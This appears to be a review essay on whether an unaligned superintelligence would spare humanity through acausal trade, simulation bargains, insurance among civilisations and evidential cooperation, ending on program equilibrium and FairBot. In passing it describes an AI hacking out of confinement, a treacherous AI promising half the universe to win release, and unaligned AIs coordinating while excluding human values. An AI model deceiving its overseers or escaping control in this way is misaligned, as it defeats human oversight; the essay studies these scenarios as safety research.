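In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares argues against the belief that agents with sophisticated decision theories are friendly to one another. He had often heard people suggest that a paperclip maker might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons.

Soares begins with a variation on Newcomb's problem. In the original, a predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take the second box alone. An agent that follows logical decision theory leaves the $1,000 behind, because agents that choose that way usually find the million. The predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for this choice to make more money on average. In Soares's variation, someone fills both boxes whatever the agent is going to do. The same agent then takes both,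 because it left the $1,000 behind in the original only to end up richer.

In a prisoner's dilemma, such an agent likewise cooperates with a copy of itself because the copy's choice depends on its own. But it betrays a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. Soares thinks that people who build an unaligned AI without knowing what it will do are like the rock. They would have handed over the world whatever the AI was going to do with it, so the AI loses nothing by keeping everything.

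Betraying the rock would be a mistake if, for example, one opponent in ten were a rock and the rest cooperated only with agents that would cooperate even with a rock. Likewise, an AI might spare humans if most of the powerful agents it expected to deal with would punish it for killing its makers. Soares doubts that many of these agents would care, or that all of them together could offer an AI as much as it would lose by giving humans half the universe.

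Humans would have more to offer if they had the AI locked up and could decide whether to release it. (Soares thinks it would hack its way out, or that some bureaucracy would release it because a competitor was close behind.) Suppose the AI promises them half the universe, and they think there is an even chance that it would keep its promise. An expected quarter of the universe seems better than anything they could expect from the next AI, so they release it. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, and that AI would have kept the whole universe. The AI has a reason to keep its promise only if the humans can tell whether it is treacherous.

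Soares expects that anyone who understood an AI that well could build an aligned one instead. One commenter objected that checking a piece of code may be easier than writing it. But people who could only check wouldn't need the bargain either. In Soares's example, they keep the AI switched off unless it writes them a second AI that they can verify would devote 99.9% of the universe to human values and 0.1% to paperclips. If it refuses, they try a different AI.

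The commenter ryan_greenblatt thought Soares was right about large shares of the universe but hadn't ruled out tiny ones, between a millionth and a trillionth. Soares had considered whether an AI might give up a single star, which he put at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, if there were even a minute chance that humans had released it because of what it would later do. Soares thought a superintelligence could rule out even that chance by studying how humans work and noticing that its makers had looked in the wrong place.

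The arguments so far concern what people in the losing world can offer. In a deal across branches, those people offer nothing, and aligned AIs in other branches trade on their behalf. Soares replied to that proposal mostly in comment threads, first under his own post and later under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

### A 20% chance and 20% of the branches

Soares first objects to mistaking credence for measure. He gives the example that there is probably more than a one-in-a-billion chance that something can travel faster than light, but that doesn't mean one photon in a billion does.

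Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of aligning AI may be unsure whether alignment is so easy that nearly every branch succeeds or so hard that nearly every branch fails. If it is easy, the winners have plenty of resources but hardly anyone to rescue. If it is hard, almost everyone needs rescuing and there are almost no winners to do it.

To show how poor the winners might be, Soares supposes that victory depends on 75 quantum events all going humanity's way, each with even odds. Every such event halves the measure of the branches that are still on course, so the winners end up with

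2⁻⁷⁵ ≈ 3 in 10²³

of the total. If the unaligned AIs have linear utility, the winners could give up their entire universe and still struggle to buy one star for each losing branch.

Soares chose the number 75 because it is roughly the point at which a whole universe stops being enough to trade for a star, not as an estimate of humanity's odds. The exact point depends on how many stars there are, and with 10²⁴ of them it would be about 80.

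The loss from delay makes a much bigger difference. The table gives the largest number of lucky events at which the winners could still fairly compensate every losing branch. It assumes 15 billion reachable galaxies with a hundred billion planets each, in line with the figures Matolcsi used for what an AI would give up by sparing Earth.

| What each unaligned AI gives up | If winners pay everything they have | If winners pay one part in ten million |
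|---|---|---|
| One planet | 70 events | 47 events |
| A year's delay, counting only the expansion of the universe | 32 events | 8 events |
| A year's delay, at Matolcsi's upper estimate | 26 events | 3 events |

The deal could fail well before the odds fall to 2⁻⁷⁵. Matolcsi accepted that if only one branch in a billion succeeded, it would be hard to offer the AI enough to keep people physically alive when that might delay it by a year. ryan_greenblatt said much the same about one branch in ten billion.

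How many lucky events humanity needs to align AI is a factual question, though a very hard one to investigate. An AI that had taken over might be able to answer it by studying the events that led to its takeover. If it found that humanity fails in nearly all branches, humans' earlier optimism would give it no reason to expect payment.

### Counting from an earlier date

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi asks why we should count only the branches that begin today. Even if humanity is doomed in almost all of those, it could still have done well in many branches that split off 200 years ago, with different people and institutions.

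He also thought that recent history was less settled than Soares suggested. A war over Taiwan could halt computer chip production, or a small country could legalise genetic experiments that produced much cleverer researchers. Neither event depends on whether alignment is easy, and he thought the combined chance of all such routes to success was very unlikely to be as low as 2⁻⁷⁵.

ryan_greenblatt made the argument with Soares's own career. Suppose that Soares is 35, and that the chance of an AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher if he had never existed. A small quantum accident 35 years ago could have decided whether his parents had him or a different child. Roughly one lucky event could then change humanity's odds by one in ten billion, and 75 of them should be able to change the odds by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Over the last ten years, perhaps ten lucky events could have spared him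 an illness and given him one more week of work, which on the same assumptions is worth about one in ten trillion.

The argument is loose, as ryan_greenblatt admitted. It averages Soares's effect over everything that might be true about alignment, but the trade depends on his effect if alignment is in fact very hard. In that case, his work might make no difference in any branch.

Matolcsi added that if Soares thought the outcome was so firmly settled, he should be buying bed nets against malaria instead of working on AI. Soares answered that he would work for a good outcome even if physics had fixed everything in advance, as long as he didn't know what the outcome would be. That is a fair reply about motivation, but Matolcsi's narrower point was that if a chance event decided whether Soares was born, and chance events in his lifetime could hardly affect the outcome, then his life's work could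 hardly affect it either.

In a later, more detailed answer, Soares said that 75 lucky events starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough, since that was "a lot of population rerolls". His best guess was that 75 starting from the present wouldn't be, though he hadn't thought about it much and expected that arguments could change his mind. He thought people who can already hear the AI's factories coming were very unlikely to be rescued by their own close counterparts.

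Going further back, however, weakens the motive to help. People in a branch that split off last week are almost the same people as the ones who die, so they strongly want to save them, but nearly everyone in that branch dies too. People in a branch that split off centuries ago may have done much better, but they have far more doomed branches to look after and less reason to care about any one of them. At the extreme, the survivors would be rescuing every species that ever built an unaligned AI.

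Soares mentions a friend who tossed a quantum coin for a treat, lost, and was sad that a different person would get to eat it. Someone who feels that way about a branch that split off seconds ago won't take much comfort from winners who split off in 1826. ryan_greenblatt expected people to care more about other branches than that. Many people alive today are over 50, so they also exist in branches that split off 35 years ago, and he thought they would care about the other versions of themselves and their children at least a tenth as much as about closer ones. How far back the count can go therefore depends partly on what the winners value, and physics and decision theory can't settle that.

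### A bet on a digit of pi

The other reply is that even if alignment is hopeless in every branch, however far back one starts, the two sides can still trade based on the uncertainty that existed before anyone had worked this out. ryan_greenblatt compared this to people betting on whether the twentieth digit of pi is odd when they haven't looked it up.

Suppose alignment is easy if the twentieth decimal of pi is odd and impossible if it is even. Before anyone calculates the digit, humanity and an unaligned AI each give themselves a 50% chance of winning everything. If both have concave utility, they would agree to share the universe whatever the digit turns out to be.

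Then someone calculates the digit, and it is 6 in every branch. So the aligned AIs that would have kept their side of the trade don't exist in any branch. If a quantum coin toss had decided the outcome, they would exist in some branches.

A causal reasoner that had taken over would keep everything. So would an evidential reasoner that knew the digit, because its choice can't be evidence about aligned AIs that it knows don't exist. Only an updateless AI might still give up half, because it would follow the policy that looked best before anyone knew the digit. It would also have to be unusually updateless. The traveller who pays the driver once she is safely in town was really rescued by him, but this AI would be giving up half for the sake of a world that is mathematically impossible.

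Two people could agree on every fact about alignment, branches and the digits of pi and still disagree about whether the AI should pay, so this dispute is about decision theory. (Whether anyone is likely to build an AI that reasons in this way is a separate matter.)

Soares agrees with the updateless choice in some cases of this kind, but he points out that nobody has a good account of how an agent should set aside a logical fact it already knows. He suggests thinking of the deal as an offer to reward the agent for deciding without using that fact. The agent should accept if the reward is worth more than being able to use the fact. A late digit of pi has few other uses, so an agent loses little by ignoring it. It loses much more by ignoring something that affects most of its other decisions, and Soares thinks the competence of one's own civilisation may be like that.

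### Which AI should the winners pay?

Even survivors with plenty of resources would have to work out which AIs to give them to. Soares points out that the AIs in the losing branches won't all make paperclips. Perhaps humanity survives in 1% of branches, 1% fill up with paperclips, 1% fill up with giant gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors can't see which AI killed their counterparts, so they would have to divide what they give among many possible goals.

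Spreading the payment across many kinds of unaligned AI does no harm by itself. If there are 99 kinds and each controls 1% of branches, then each should get a ninety-ninth of the payment anyway. The commenter avturchin made a similar point about resurrecting the dead. Someone who tried to recreate a lost friend from random data would almost certainly create a stranger. But if people in every branch did the same, each stranger would be somebody's lost friend in another branch, and somebody elsewhere would probably have recreated the first person's friend.

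The survivors waste whatever they give to AIs that nobody built in any branch. Soares measures this waste with entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pick out one possibility from a range. If the survivors' guesses have 30 bits more entropy than the real range of AIs, only about a billionth of what they give goes to AIs that exist, and each further bit halves that share.

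Soares illustrates the difficulty with a chamber of gas that was squeezed into one corner long ago and has since spread out evenly. You can easily invent a plausible arrangement of the particles as they are now, but inventing one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards is enormously harder, because almost none of them would. He thinks the survivors face the same problem. They can easily imagine an AI that humans might have built, but most such AIs don't belong to any history that happened.

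Matolcsi didn't see how this could affect his simulation scheme, where the simulators can see what each AI wants before they reward it. He offered a counterexample with only two AIs and no other branches. One makes paperclips in the real world, and the other makes corkscrews in a simulation that aliens run in another galaxy. God tells both that they are the only AIs and that one of them is simulated. If the simulated AI gives up a planet, the aliens will give it ten real ones, but if the real AI gives one up, it gets nothing in return.

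Neither AI can tell whether it is real or simulated, so each expects to gain ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 planets by giving up one planet. The real AI spares a planet even though the aliens never guessed that it wanted paperclips. They only had to simulate an AI that couldn't tell its situation from the real AI's.

Soares replied that the argument depends on what God tells them. Without God's assurance, an AI would have to estimate for itself how likely it was to be simulated. If simulators choose what to simulate from a range with N bits of entropy, the chance that any one simulation matches what the AI sees around it is about 2⁻ᴺ. An AI in a world that could be real should therefore be almost sure that the world is real, unless the simulators run an enormous number of simulations.

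How much this matters depends on N. Suppose that the real world and the simulators' world have equal measure, and that the simulators give the AI ten planets for each one it spares. The AI should accept if the odds that it is simulated are at least 1 to 10. If N is 30, about 107 million simulations would be enough, and the simulators would give up about a billion planets, or 1% of a galaxy. If N is 75, they would need about 25 times the number of planets within reach.

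Matolcsi proposed a bet on the argument, to be decided by a panel of judges. While they were working out the terms, Soares conceded that the simulators' uncertainty needn't make simulated worlds rarer in the sense that matters, because the simulations take place in branches that have plenty of measure. The simulators may also be able to avoid guessing. They could watch for real aliens in their own territory who are about to launch an unaligned AI, and offer the deal to that AI. Because such an AI is real, it automatically comes from the right range. An unaligned AI on Earth couldn't easily rule out that some older civilisation was watching it in the same way.

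Another commenter, dxu, thought Soares had conceded too much. Most histories simulators might invent match nothing in reality, dxu argued, so an ideal reasoner whose surroundings fit a real history should still conclude that it probably isn't in an invented one. Soares agreed that this would make a superintelligence hard to fool, but he thought it hardly mattered because the simulators could still wait for real aliens.

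The remaining dispute is largely factual and concerns how well an AI could distinguish a real history from a good imitation. Matolcsi saw no reason why an AI that had just seized power would know more about the range of real histories than the mature superintelligences that designed the imitation. The alternative, waiting for aliens, works only if aliens are common enough and an older civilisation could hide from them using few resources.

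### Insurance with other civilisations

If almost no human branches succeed at alignment, humanity might still get help from other species. ryan_greenblatt suggested a form of mutual insurance among civilisations that are unsure whether they can align their AIs. Under a shared policy, those that succeed would give resources to the AIs of those that fail, in return for those AIs sparing their makers.

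Soares summarised the scheme with round numbers. Each successful civilisation spends a millionth of its resources on the others. One member in a thousand succeeds. The unaligned AIs charge a thousand times the fair price, to cover distance and transaction costs and to make the deal better than rival offers. The share that each failed civilisation can expect is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²,

or one trillionth of the universe within its reach.

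By the table's figures, that is about one and a half billion planets, far more than people need to survive on Earth. But it would compensate the AI for less than two days of delay if the expansion of the universe is the only source of loss, and for less than an hour at Matolcsi's upper estimate. If successful members gave a thousandth of their resources instead of a millionth, it would compensate for about five years or five weeks, respectively. Insurance at Soares's premium would therefore save people only if the AI could spare Earth with almost no delay.

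Soares doubted that the scheme would deliver even this much, partly because its members may all fail together, as when neighbours on the same river insure one another against floods. He thinks that in many of the cases where humanity dies, Dath Ilan (a fictional civilisation far more competent than ours) could solve alignment but Earth couldn't come close. Other species that look about as competent as humans would then fail too. Pooling risk with them would be little better than pooling it with every branch of human history since about 12,000 years ago.

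ryan_greenblatt accepted that failures would be strongly correlated but didn't think they would be correlated enough. If humanity has an 85% chance of losing control to an AI, as he understood Soares to believe, he thought that more than one civilisation in a thousand would still succeed even in the worst tenth of cases. His own view was more hopeful. He put humanity's chance of losing control at about 35%, and guessed that 30% of similar civilisations would succeed even in the worst tenth of cases.

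Even if only one member in a trillion succeeded, and the other figures stayed the same, each failed civilisation could expect about one and a half planets. The correlation would have to be extreme before the pool couldn't provide a single Earth, but a much weaker correlation would already make compensation for delay impossible.

An unaligned AI may also prefer some other deal to the pool's offer, and the successful civilisations may have better uses for the resources they would put into insurance. Soares imagines a civilisation that worries a small group of rogues might launch an AI too early. That civilisation could probably work out exactly what the rogues' AI would want and make it an offer directly, which looks like a much safer use of its resources than rescuing strangers.

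He also worried about what alien rescuers would buy. For example, they might give every human freedom and a budget of wishes, which many people might not survive. These worries are all about factual questions, including how alike civilisations are, what unaligned AIs could sell elsewhere, and how well one species could understand another's wishes.

Soares's remaining objection, which is about decision theory, is that the pool makes sense only to members who decide without considering how competent they are. A civilisation that could already see it was likely to succeed would be giving resources to many others that had almost no chance. Soares compares the offer to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. He expects competent civilisations to think a little longer and find better partners. ryan_greenblatt replied that it is normal to buy insurance before learning how risky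 one is. People would share the cost of cancer treatment with a ten-year-old who hasn't started smoking, but not with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour.

Matolcsi and Soares also disagreed about whether humanity's own willingness to give up resources matters. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi argued that if humans would give up resources after winning, others probably would too, so the decision partly belongs to the people it saves. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. Soares thought the child deserved almost none of the credit. Matolcsi found the comparison unfair if the rescuers were genetic copies of people alive today, because their decisions would be closely correlated with ours.

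One long reply to Soares and ryan_greenblatt proposed that an aligned AI take part in the scheme instead of humans. Humans can't make their decisions depend on what aliens do, but an aligned AI could. How hard alignment had been for its makers isn't part of how it reasons, so it could treat that fact like an unknown digit of pi, even while taking account of humanity's physical history up to roughly the present. Other updateless AIs would then value its promises according to its earlier chance of existing, not the figure of 2⁻⁷⁵. That chance is about 15% if humanity has an 85% chance of failure.

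The reply also expected much of the resources to come from AIs that didn't want insurance. An insurance buyer cares about being rescued in reality, so it may not want a partner who turns out not to exist. But an AI that wants more resources in expectation could accept such a partner at a discount. The aligned AI would offer it generous terms, and it could use the gains for other trades.

This could fail if the other AIs have something better to do with their resources, or strongly dislike what they would have to provide in return. Finding suitable partners could also take more resources than the trade was worth. The reply also expresses uncertainty about how many AIs built on Earth would reason updatelessly.

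The author guessed, with a question mark, that there was a 30% chance humanity would largely survive a failure of alignment through some kind of insurance trade. This isn't an overall chance of survival, because it applies only if alignment has failed and people haven't largely survived in some easier way. The guess also assumes that many powerful AIs would honour bargains with partners they know don't exist.

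## What if many civilisations took part?

In an insurance pool, each member has to predict that the others will honour the policy. Evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Oesterheld called multiverse-wide superrationality, requires much less knowledge of the others, because each agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the others choose.

### Cooperating with people who think alike

Oesterheld starts from a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't talk to one another. Anyone who replies "C" gives each of the other 19 players $2, and anyone who replies "D" gets $5. A player earns $5 more by replying D, whatever the others do. But if all twenty reason that way, each gets $5, whereas if all reply C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38.

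The letter adds that Hofstadter picked the players because they think alike about such problems. A player who chooses C can therefore expect more of the others to choose it too. If her choice raises each other player's chance of choosing C by 14 percentage points, she expects to gain 0.14 × $38 = $5.32, more than the $5 she gives up.

People on Earth rarely think that much alike, and they usually have better evidence of what others will do than their own choices. But in a big enough universe, a much weaker correlation would be enough. With a million other players, our cooperation would only need to raise each one's chance of cooperating by 0.0003 percentage points. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of distant agents don't correlate with us at all. If that leaves a billion who do, and our cooperation raises each one's chance of cooperating by one percentage point, we can expect ten million more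 to cooperate.

In his example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains. She could reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or build a happy and artistic society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere. Far away, an agent who cares only about art lives where both art and misery are plentiful, and could relieve the misery with few resources. If the two think alike, each can take her own generosity as evidence that the other will be generous too.

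### Three worlds with different opportunities

Suppose an aligned AI controls a world rich in iron, a paperclip maker controls a cold world that suits computers, and a third AI, which wants only mathematical proofs, controls a warm world with plenty of water. The table shows how much each world yields if it makes only one thing.

| World controlled by | Happy lives | Paperclips | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
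| Aligned AI | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Paperclip maker | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Proof finder | 30 | 5 | 10 |

If each of the three AIs pursues its own goal, they produce 10 happy lives, 10 paperclips and 10 proofs. If each maximises the unweighted sum of all three, the aligned AI makes paperclips, the paperclip maker finds proofs, and the proof finder supports happy lives, giving 30 of each. All three AIs gain even though their utilities are linear, because their worlds suit different goals.

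The aligned AI gets nothing from the paperclip maker it helps, but it benefits from the proof finder, which it doesn't help. Oesterheld argues that participants in this kind of cooperation don't have to help those who help them, because each relies on the others reasoning as it does.

Suppose each AI joins the compromise but gives its own goal four times the weight of any other. The aligned AI scores 10 lives at 40 and 30 paperclips at 30, so it goes back to making lives. The others do the same, and the gains disappear. Doubling the weight would not have changed what they make, because each world is three times as good at making something else. Treutlein proves that when the trade-offs between goals change smoothly, any difference between the participants' weights leaves a possible gain unused. The participants should therefore all maximise the same weighted sum.

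Equal weights won't always be acceptable. If the proof finder's world could support only 3 lives, the proof finder would make proofs instead. The aligned AI would still make paperclips, so human values would have given up 10 lives and gained none. Oesterheld wants weights that give every participant the same expected gain. One option is to rescale the utility functions so that they all vary equally, but Treutlein constructs a case in which this leaves one party worse off than it would be without a compromise. The weights also depend on when the participants choose them. Before they know what each world is good for, a set of weights may benefit everyone in expectation, although someone will later regret it. Oesterheld thinks they should choose the weights before they know this and keep to them.

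### How beliefs about the others enter

Treutlein models the choice of compromise as a bargaining problem, although nobody actually bargains. An agent that wants to find the same compromise as similar agents has reason to pick one that follows from a few plausible axioms. Treutlein thinks Nash's solution is a good candidate.

In his model, each of n players lives in a separate universe and has a type, which consists of its values and its opportunities. When n is large, a player's own universe hardly matters to its total, and its expected utility is roughly

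(n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t).

Here p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to another player being of type t′, and u(t′, t) is what a player of type t′ produces for the goals of type t. The sum runs over all types, including the player's own. With two types, cooperation pays when

p(other type) × what its cooperation gives you > p(your type) × what your type gives up.

The loss on the right arises because players who share your goals also reason as you do. If you compromise, they do too, and your goals are less fully met in all their universes.

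Treutlein shows that doubting whether a type of agent's choices correlate with yours has the same effect as believing that the type is rarer. So a large universe makes up for weak correlation with agents in general, but it can't make up for correlating much less with agents who have other goals than with those who share yours.

The table applies his formulas to two types in symmetric positions, each giving the other the weight in the left-hand column. For logarithmic utility, each player has a billion units of resources.

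| Weight given to the other type | Share of resources it gets (square root) | Gain from cooperating (square root) | Share of resources it gets (logarithmic) | Gain from cooperating (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 1% | 0.7% |

The gains shrink roughly with the square of the weight if utility is square-root, because each side expects less from the other and also offers it less. They shrink much more slowly if utility is logarithmic.

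These results assume that the value of what happens in different universes adds up, as it would for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible. They don't cover someone who cares about average happiness across all universes. Treutlein also assumes a finite number of players who start from the same prior beliefs, and he thinks that dropping the shared prior could reduce the gains or invalidate the analysis.

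### When would a group break away?

Treutlein proves that beliefs of the form "if I choose this compromise, the others will too" can support any outcome that everyone likes at least as much as having each player pursue its own goal. If the players' choices are independent, each player pursues its own goal. Correlation between their choices therefore makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't determine which compromise they reach.

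A compromise may also fail because some participants would do better without the rest. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players can get 5 each by cooperating with each other. A third can gain a lot from their help but can offer little in return. Nash's solution for all three gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the first two would rather cooperate without the third.

In another example, three players get 5, 5 and 15 without cooperation. An agreement among all three could raise these payoffs to 6, 6 and 17. But the first two players can get 8 each by compromising with each other, which leaves the third with 5. No stable agreement here gives the third player even the 15 it would get without cooperation.

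Treutlein proves that some stable outcome always exists if the values of different universes add up and nobody makes threats. But a player can then count on only what it would get if the others compromised among themselves in the way that was worst for it, which may be less than it would have had if nobody cooperated.

Human values could easily be in the third player's position. If aligned AIs control very few worlds, the unaligned AIs might lose almost nothing by compromising only with one another. Oesterheld's partial answer is that an agent that finds a pretext for excluding others gets evidence that others will find one for excluding it. This answer is weaker for an AI in a large majority, which has little to fear from exclusion.

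### What share would human values get?

Treutlein weights each type in Nash's solution by how common it is. Otherwise a type could gain influence if someone described it as two types with identical goals. This weighting can greatly reduce a small party's share. Suppose aligned AIs control 1% of worlds, paperclip makers control the rest, and both have square-root utility. Nash's solution gives human values about 0.72% of each world with equal bargaining weights, but about 0.03% with weights of 1% and 99%.

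Human values would get a much larger share if evolved species with similar values were common and aligned their own AIs. If this happened on 10% of worlds instead of 1%, human values would get about 2.6% of each world, a hundred times as much. But the additional support would go to the values these species shared. Many might want happy lives and less suffering, while few would care about human music.

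The outcome also depends on how much the unaligned AIs differ from one another. If 99 of them have different goals and control 1% of worlds each, then human values are one of a hundred equal parties and get 1% of every world. Variety among the unaligned AIs therefore helps human values, if all of them take part. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) raises the possibility that almost all failures of alignment lead to AIs that are "misaligned" in the same direction. Human values would then be a small party bargaining with a single large one.

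In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld expects AI goals to depend on what the makers wanted and what they could technically specify. Many AIs might pursue a simplified version of their makers' values, which could make them better partners than an AI that maximises paperclips. Others might have seized control of their own reward signal and care about little else. Nobody in another universe can offer such an AI anything it wants, so it has no reason to take part. The same is true of an AI that wants paperclips only in its own region of space.

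Human values also have to concern distant places for a compromise of this kind to satisfy them. In the example of the three worlds, all 30 happy lives are in the proof finder's world, and the aligned AI's own world contains only paperclips. That is a good result for someone who wants happy lives to exist somewhere, but a terrible one for someone who wants her own children to live. The compromise produces each good wherever that takes the fewest resources, so it would spare the people on a conquered Earth only if that were a resource-efficient way to satisfy somebody's values.

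### Futures with aligned and unaligned AI

If humans succeed in aligning AI, they can leave most of these calculations to it. It would know far more about what other civilisations value, and it would decide what to do with the resources. Oesterheld therefore thinks the most important practical step may be to make sure future superintelligences reason correctly about decision theory. Mistakes made before such an AI exists could still do serious harm. People might make a rash commitment, or an early AI might learn facts about other agents that remove its reason to cooperate with them.

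If humans fail to align their AI, the result depends on whether that AI takes part. If it does, it would give some weight to the values of evolved species, including any they share with humans. This gives developers a reason to prefer AI designs that would still look for mutually beneficial deals if alignment failed.

The same reasoning also gives humans some reason to care about the goals of distant unaligned AIs, if human choices are evidence about what those AIs do. A takeover on Earth would then be slightly less bad if it served goals that many of them shared. The adjustment is probably small, since human choices are likely to be weak evidence about such AIs, and nobody knows which goals they share. Oesterheld accepts that the correlation between humans and AIs may be much weaker than between humans and other evolved minds, but still thinks humans should try to cooperate with the AIs.

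### Shared norms instead of shared goals

Some people who have worked on acausal trade expect civilisations to converge on norms more than on a weighted sum of goals. They think the most likely norms concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, which others may cross only with the consent of whoever is inside. A civilisation following such a norm wouldn't enter another's territory uninvited. This norm is much easier to guess than the utility functions of a billion strangers, and most beings that want to go on existing have a reason to support it.

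Such a norm would protect people on Earth more directly than the compromise in the three-world example, but it would give human values nothing beyond humanity's own territory. It also leaves open whose boundaries count, so unaligned AIs might respect one another's boundaries and ignore those of the species that built them. The people who expect these norms don't think AI systems would discover and obey them automatically, since humans have long known similar norms and often break them.

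Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* combines the two ideas. A newly built AI assumes that an older and stronger one must exist, so it simulates that AI and negotiates with the simulation. The simulated AI says it had the same fear when it first woke up. They agree that whichever is stronger will protect the weaker one's values, either by merging goals or by leaving it a star system. They also agree to spare any living species that might one day build a superintelligence.

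The clause about living species would save humans, but it is the hardest to justify. A reader of the story objected that an AI which already exists gains nothing by sparing species that might later build rivals, and would do better to make peace with the AIs it meets and conquer everyone else. In the story, the older AI threatens to destroy any AI that hasn't promised to spare living species, so the norm depends on enforcement that would be dangerous and take a lot of resources.

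Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for any beings whose preferences and agreements dominate reality at the largest scale. They might be old civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists and may have norms, partly because its members could coordinate by modelling one another's choices. Humans would then have both moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms, as an immigrant has reason to obey the laws of a new country.

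The share left for human values would depend on the host's rules. Bostrom mentions one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilisations. For example, a civilisation that lost its world to an AI might keep its vote if votes went to civilisations, but would have none if they went to whoever controlled the energy. Bostrom argues that humans shouldn't insist on whichever rule they like best.

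### How alike must the participants be?

The main objection to evidential cooperation is that the choices of agents with very different minds may be too weakly correlated to justify it. Suppose the three-world example has many worlds of each kind. If an aligned AI cooperates, every other aligned AI that follows its reasoning gives up 10 lives, and every proof finder that follows it provides 30. The aligned AI should therefore cooperate only if its choice gives at least a third as much evidence about what proof finders do as about what other aligned AIs do.

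Oesterheld replies that a way of making decisions is compatible with almost any goal, so agents can reason alike while wanting different things. The argument for cooperating is also much the same whatever an agent's goal. But an agent may learn from its own choice mostly about agents in nearly the same situation, and those agents will often share its goals.

For human values, the most important correlation is between the choices of aligned and unaligned superintelligences, and it could be stronger than the correlation between the choices of humans and AIs. Two AIs built by similar methods might reason almost identically and differ only in what they want, like the pair in the mad scientist's puzzle. But an unaligned AI might find that its choice is strong evidence of what other unaligned AIs choose and very weak evidence of what aligned ones choose. It could then get most of the available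 gains by compromising only with other unaligned AIs.

Even an agent that knows how similar it is to the others may struggle to work out what its own choice indicates about theirs. It has to predict what a similar but not identical agent would do in a similar but not identical situation, while that agent is trying to predict it. Treutlein thinks the two can't settle their beliefs first and then choose, because each one's commitments affect what the other should expect. A reader of his draft cited this difficulty as a reason to doubt that the idea has practical implications for humans.

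Knowing what others do can also destroy the correlation. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reliably tells each player in Hofstadter's game that almost all the others have chosen D. A player's own choice then gives her no further evidence about the others, so she chooses D as well, and so does nearly everyone else. A superintelligence might be in the same position if it could predict in detail how other civilisations behave. Oesterheld answers that AIs will probably think about this kind of cooperation before they know that much, and that they should commit to it at that point.

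## Would AI systems reason and commit as the bargain needs?

Oesterheld's advice to commit early assumes that an AI has goals definite enough to bargain over and that other agents can tell whether it will keep its word. It also assumes that the AI can bind itself without provoking a fight and that it cares about deals whose benefits it can't cause. Nobody is deliberately building an AI like this, so these traits would have to come from training or from changes the AI later makes to itself.

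### Goals that two AIs could combine

The mathematics of bargaining assumes that each AI has a utility function, but developers don't write one into a modern AI. They train a neural network, a huge set of numbers that they adjust little by little until the system behaves as they want. If the network has goals, they may be scattered among everything else it has learned. Dai argued that AIs would coordinate more easily than humans because they could merge their utility functions. A critic replied that AIs without explicit utility functions could hardly do this more easily than humans can.

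Dai thought such AIs could still negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise between theirs. He compared this to a couple raising children, but expected AIs to find it much easier and more effective. He also expected self-improving AIs to end up with explicit goals, because an AI with a stable statement of its goals is harder to manipulate, drifts less and can coordinate more easily.

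Another objection was that an AI's utility function might be encoded in its network in a form that nobody could write down. Dai answered that two AIs could merge without writing their functions down. Each could isolate the part of its network that scores outcomes, and their successor could maximise a weighted average of the scores. If some AIs' goals could not be separated in this way, he expected other AIs, nearly as intelligent but with separable goals, to outcompete them by merging.

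Averaging the scores of two networks is riskier than averaging counts of paperclips and thumbtacks. The networks may score outcomes on different scales, and Dai accepts that the AIs would probably have to look inside the networks to set the weights. The scores may also be wrong in unfamiliar cases. A network that learned to recognise paperclips from photographs might give its top score to a very good photograph of a paperclip, and a superintelligence searching for the highest total would find such mistakes.

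Dai's point about competition is weakest in the case that matters most to humans. Competition favours AIs that can merge, but only if several AIs compete for long enough. The cross-world claim is about an unaligned AI that takes over before it has any rivals, and such an AI never faces this competition. If the unaligned AI's goals were still a jumble, an aligned AI in another world would have to predict both which AI humans had built and what that AI would decide it wanted on reflection.

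Dai also thought human values would be at a disadvantage, because AIs with simple goals would find it easier to make their goals explicit and to agree on compromises. Two AIs could describe a mixture of paperclips and thumbtacks in one sentence and check that their successor had that goal, whereas people don't agree on what human values are.

### Cooperation by proof

Even if two AIs have definite goals, each still needs to know that the other will keep the deal. Game theorists study an idealized case in which two players each submit a program, and each program reads the other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. If both programs cooperate, each player gets 2 points, and if both betray, each gets 1. If only one betrays, its owner gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could score more by switching to a different program.

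One safe way to cooperate is to submit a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies get 2 points each, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, call this program CliqueBot. But two CliqueBots written in different programming languages would defect against each other.

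LaVictoire and colleagues propose a more flexible program, FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise betrays. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit it. But it's hard to see what two FairBots would do together. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual betrayal seems as consistent as mutual cooperation.

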